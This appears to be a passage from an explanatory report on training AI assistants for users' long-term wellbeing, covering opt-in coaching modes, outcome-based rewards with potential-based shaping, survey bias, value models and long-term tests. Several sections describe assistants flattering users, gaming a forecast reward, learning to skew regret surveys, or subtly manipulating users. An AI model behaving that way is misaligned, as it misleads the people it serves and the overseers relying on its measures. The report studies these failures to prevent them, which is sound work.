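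Users will leave a coach that only nags, so Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give a short reason whenever it pushes back. The reason should refer to the user's stated goals or to the evidence, without moralising. The assistant could say to Ruth, "You told me you wanted to know where you stand, and you can't learn that from a three-word text." Ruth can then ask for the kind reading anyway tonight, change her goal, or switch to the concierge.

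The assistant would also look for patterns across conversations. Anderson and colleagues list repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. When it noticed one, it would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. It would press harder or suggest outside help only if that failed or the stakes were high.

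A provider could imitate all this cheaply by adding instructions to an existing model. Anderson and colleagues think the imitation wouldn't last, because a model trained to win approval keeps going back to seeking it. The results for ChatGPT for Teens fit this view, since OpenAI built the teen mode from settings and filters rather than as a separate model. They don't prove it, because better instructions might have worked.

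Ruth would still have to choose the coach setting, and in September she probably wouldn't. Someone may also choose the concierge in March to book trains and never think about the setting again. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant ask about the setting when the conversation changes, so even a concierge must briefly act like a coach at times.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't test the three roles. The closest evidence is the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which being challenged made no difference to people's mood. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people who ask for a coach may take criticism better than people who are assigned one.

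### Training on how things turned out

One of Common Sense Media's testers posed as a teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. Mid-conversation, ChatGPT showed two answers and asked, "Which response do you prefer?" This was a very bad time to collect a preference. A wellbeing mode would need some other signal to train on, and Anderson and colleagues describe several that vary widely in cost.

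The easiest approach is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A human or automatic judge could check whether a reply to Ruth helps her bear not knowing, invites her to consider Paul's side, and comforts her without endorsing her conclusion. The score is ready within seconds, like a thumbs-up. But these features may not lead to better lives when an assistant produces them on demand, so someone has to check them against real outcomes first.

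Users have to report those outcomes themselves. A provider could follow up with users who agree to it, asking days or weeks later how things went. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, along with questions about the particular decision, such as whether Ruth has spoken to Paul and is glad she did. They would at first use the answers only to compare assistants, and would train assistants on them once researchers had shown that the answers measure something worthwhile.

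With enough answers, a company could train a second model to read half a conversation and forecast how it will turn out. The assistant would then get feedback on each reply without waiting for the actual outcome. The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations, or months of them, and prefer those that ended in less regret. The company then doesn't have to work out which reply did the damage, but it needs to know the outcome of every conversation it compares.

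The best evidence that later feedback can improve an assistant comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained one using feedback from simulated shoppers who had found out what they had bought. That training had the advantage of a clear outcome, but training for personal advice would have to rely heavily on the forecasts, which can be used rightly or wrongly.

### How to use a forecast as a reward

The obvious design, rewarding the assistant with the forecast itself after each reply, would teach it to keep the user talking. Suppose the forecast is a number from 0 to 1 for how well things will go for Ruth, and it is now 0.5. Ten more replies that leave it unchanged would still add 5 points to the assistant's total reward.

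A method called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues analysed in 1999, avoids this by paying only for changes in the forecast:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the conversation before and after a reply. The potential, Φ, is the forecast at each point, and *F* is the bonus the assistant receives on top of the reward for the real outcome. The number γ discounts later rewards unless it is set to 1.

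Suppose the forecast is 0.3 when Ruth pastes in the text. It rises to 0.5 when the assistant asks what she hopes to find out, then falls to 0.2 when the assistant tells her that Paul is surely just tired. When the conversation ends, the method sets the potential to 0.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks what she hopes to find out | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
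| It says Paul is surely just tired | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| The conversation ends | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.3 |

The bonuses show straight away that the question helped and the comfort hurt. They add up to −0.3, the starting forecast with a minus sign. Any other conversation from the same start would have the same total, because each forecast along the way is added once and subtracted once. Ten more replies that kept the forecast at 0.5 would now earn no bonus. Since the total is always the same, the bonuses can't change which way of answering is best. That still depends on the reward for the real outcome, and the bonuses only help the assistant find the best way sooner.

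The last forecast is set to zero because, if it stayed at, say, 0.9, the assistant could gain by steering each conversation to a point where the forecasting model gave a high forecast, whether or not Ruth was better off.

This guarantee also holds when the company rewards the wrong outcome, and shaping then speeds up learning towards that outcome. An assistant whose final reward is Ruth's satisfaction at the end of the week would more quickly become good at satisfying her, and she might still be asking about Paul in November. Anderson and colleagues say that shaping helps to identify which reply deserves the credit, but doesn't help to specify the goal. When most people never answer the follow-up, a company may also be tempted to use the forecast in place of the missing outcome. The assistant can then earn a high reward by raising the forecast without improving the outcome.

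### Who answers in November?

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for advice about their partners, and months later 700 are glad of it and 300 regret it. The provider surveys them all. If 60 per cent of the satisfied users reply but only 20 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do, perhaps because they have stopped using the assistant, the provider receives 420 good reports and 60 bad ones. Regret then appears to affect 12.5 per cent of users rather than 30 per cent. The bias could run the other way if angry people are keener to answer. A company that trained on the replies in this example would also learn most from the people it had served best.

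Following up with people also reduces privacy. To ask Ruth a sensible question in November, the provider must keep a record of what she said about Paul in April, and Paul never agreed to that. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously and want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They also point out that companies already train on engagement and retention with little outside scrutiny. That is fair, but some providers have not earned much trust in how they handle the data they already hold. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI can train on teenagers' chats unless the teenagers or their parents opt out.

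The answers would also become a new proxy as soon as anyone trained on them. If the provider rewards low regret, an assistant could avoid ever suggesting a hard conversation, because nobody will blame it for a conversation that didn't happen. It could also lower people's hopes until they had little to regret, much as Alice's assistant made her content to eat badly. The provider could skew the answers too, by sending its questions after a pleasant exchange. As a precaution, it could keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. If reported regret falls but those measures don't change, the assistant has probably learned to influence the answers.

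### Recording what people care about

Regret depends on what someone cared about, so an assistant that knew this might not have to wait for regret. Edelman and colleagues think neither a list of choices nor a page of written principles can properly record what a person cares about. They propose "thick models of value", which would store a person's values together with the reasons for them and the links between them. Such a model would have rules for what counts as a value, so that a craving or a passing fashion isn't included just because it affected what someone did.

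One version treats values as the things a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. If a user says he wants to live healthily, the assistant would find out whether he is thinking of the pleasure of exercise or of his blood test results, because these lead to different advice. If Ruth said that what matters to her with Paul is being able to speak frankly, the assistant could mention the talk for a reason she had given.

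Klingefjord and others tried this on a public question by having a chatbot interview Americans about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some people began with a verdict, such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible. When the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in such a conversation, they mentioned things like whether she had a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then compared pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph and used it to find the values that people considered wisest in that situation. In a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

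That is an impressive figure for a question about abortion, but it measures whether people accept the procedure used to produce a set of values. Turning those values into answers is a separate step, and the figure doesn't show whether the girl would fare better with those answers.

Klingefjord's method excludes anything that someone values only as a means to something else. But if Ruth says that she values a calm evening for its own sake, the assistant must again weigh calm against frankness. The method also relies on a chatbot to conduct the interview, and Edelman and colleagues warn that over a long conversation it gets hard to separate what users want from what the model suggested and they accepted. They hope a stricter definition of values will help, but they list the difference between real moral assistance and subtle manipulation among their open questions. They also say that thick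 models are still mostly theoretical.

They also propose that an intermediary bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay the assistant's maker according to how much the assistant had benefited those users, judged by their own values. With a flat subscription, the maker earns the same whether or not Ruth ever talks to Paul, but under this contract it would earn more if the assistant did her good. The contract needs a measure of benefit that the maker can't inflate, though, because the maker would have a financial incentive to do so.

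### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for changing the aim of AI alignment. Its authors include people at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper compares alignment to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied mental illness and learned little about what makes a life go well. Alignment researchers have likewise concentrated on preventing harm, with some success. Early language models refused almost no harmful requests, and recent ones refuse more than 97 per cent. But an assistant can refuse every harmful request and still flatter Ruth, since nothing she asks for is forbidden.

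Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to keep the safeguards but also aim directly at flourishing. They suggest that a model with this aim might avoid flattery and similar faults without a separate fix for each. Their evidence comes from people, whose psychiatric symptoms sometimes improve with methods designed to build strengths. It is an open question whether language models work the same way.

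They are aware that a provider could present its own opinions as "flourishing". Under what they call consented guidance, the user authorises the assistant to help her act on her own higher goals, and someone who prefers an assistant that simply follows instructions can have one. Like the opt-in mode of Anderson and colleagues, this is limited to people who ask for it. Flourishing is also harder to test for than refusals. A laboratory can count how often a model declines to help with a weapon, but researchers disagree about what counts as flourishing, and it varies between cultures and between stages of life.

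### An assistant that belongs to its user

All of these proposals leave the provider in charge of the assistant. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) instead proposes a model that imitates one user's values and preferences and works only for that person. Branwen, who has founded a start-up to develop the idea, thinks commercial chatbots serve the companies that own them and that their single agreeable personality suits nobody in particular.

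Ruth's guardian angel would learn from her emails, chats and notes. Ordinary assistants personalise their answers by keeping short notes about the user, while the underlying model stays the same. Branwen would keep training the model, so that each correction Ruth made changed it permanently. When it wasn't sure what she would want, it would ask her. Branwen speculates that it would also resist fraud better, because a model that thinks as Ruth does would have no reason to send her passwords to a stranger who asks for them.

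He counts engagement against the assistant, because whenever it needs Ruth, it is either asking something it should have known or has work it couldn't do. He wants it to ask many questions at the start, then fewer, until only a handful of hard ones are left each day. An advertiser would pay for nearly the opposite. He doesn't want the questions to stop entirely, since an assistant that never asks is probably guessing.

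Branwen tells designers to plan for the assistant to cost more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. He estimates that continual training costs at least three times as much as ordinary use, though a smaller model might offset some of that. The assistant would also hold the most sensitive existing record of Ruth's life. He doubts that people want to maintain the hardware at home, so he would run the assistant on tamper-proof servers that exchange only encrypted messages with her. He expects to start with executives and researchers and bring the price down later.

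If it worked, this proposal would do more about the provider gap than any of the others, because a company that earns its money from subscriptions and can't read Ruth's data has little to gain from steering her to a worse hotel. It would do much less about the gap between Ruth tonight and Ruth in November. Branwen says Ruth could trust the assistant as much as she trusts herself, but that isn't enough when the subject is Paul, because a perfect imitation of her in September would also want to hear that he still cares.

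He does want a guardian angel to help people develop their ideals and not settle for the preferences they happen to have. But he rules out any guidance that doesn't come from the user and makes self-development mainly the user's job. An assistant that keeps to both principles could remind Ruth of a resolution she made in April. If she had never resolved anything, it would have little basis for guiding her.

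Branwen thinks public benchmarks are useless for such a system, because only the user can say whether it has understood her. He would track one person over time, recording how often she endorses its work, how much she edits its drafts and how often she regrets a decision. These measures are sensible for a writing assistant, but for a confidant they have the flaw that Kirk and colleagues identified, because Ruth would be judging it by standards it had helped to form. So far he has only been exploring a prototype trained on his own writings. He would see it as a good sign if it could turn one sentence into an essay he was willing to publish, but that would test productivity rather than wellbeing.

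### Testing for slow harm

Most standard tests of language models score one reply at a time. Laukkonen and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, which tests for false answers, and HarmBench, which covers 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. Researchers could write a similar test for wellbeing, in which a judge scored each reply for warmth, honesty and respect for the user's independence. An answer telling Ruth that busy people write short messages, and that she could always ask him, might deserve 8 out of 10. Sixty such answers would also average 8, and the score would not reflect the seven months.

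Product features can miss slow harm for the same reason. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT for Teens would suggest breaks. Common Sense Media sent nearly 2,000 prompts and saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Its testers saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats. According to Engadget, OpenAI has reported that fewer than 2 per cent of teenage users spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT. Ruth's visits last a few minutes, so neither the reminders nor a count of three-hour sessions would pick her out.

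A better test would give the assistant Ruth's whole history and compare its reply to her first request with its reply to the sixtieth. If the two are the same, the assistant isn't using the history. Anderson and colleagues ask for tests of this type, which check whether repeated conversations entrench a belief or deepen someone's reliance, and whether some groups of users get more agreement than others. Researchers can run them in an afternoon with simulated users. But a simulated Ruth's regret in November is also a model's output, so these tests can show how an assistant behaves but can't measure its effect on people.

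Measuring long-term effects requires following real people over time. Denton and colleagues point out that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale. But a provider could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its assistant and survey both groups six months later. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,300 responses per version. Even if only one person in ten replied, it would need to ask 63,000 people per version, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

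A company could use such a trial to choose which version to release, but it might have replaced both by the time the results came in. The quicker tests are therefore worth repeating with each new model. Common Sense Media did this when it ran the same prompts before and after a launch and found that the later responses included fewer hotline numbers. Anderson and colleagues want any provider that advertises a wellbeing mode to publish such comparisons and state what it trained the mode to achieve.
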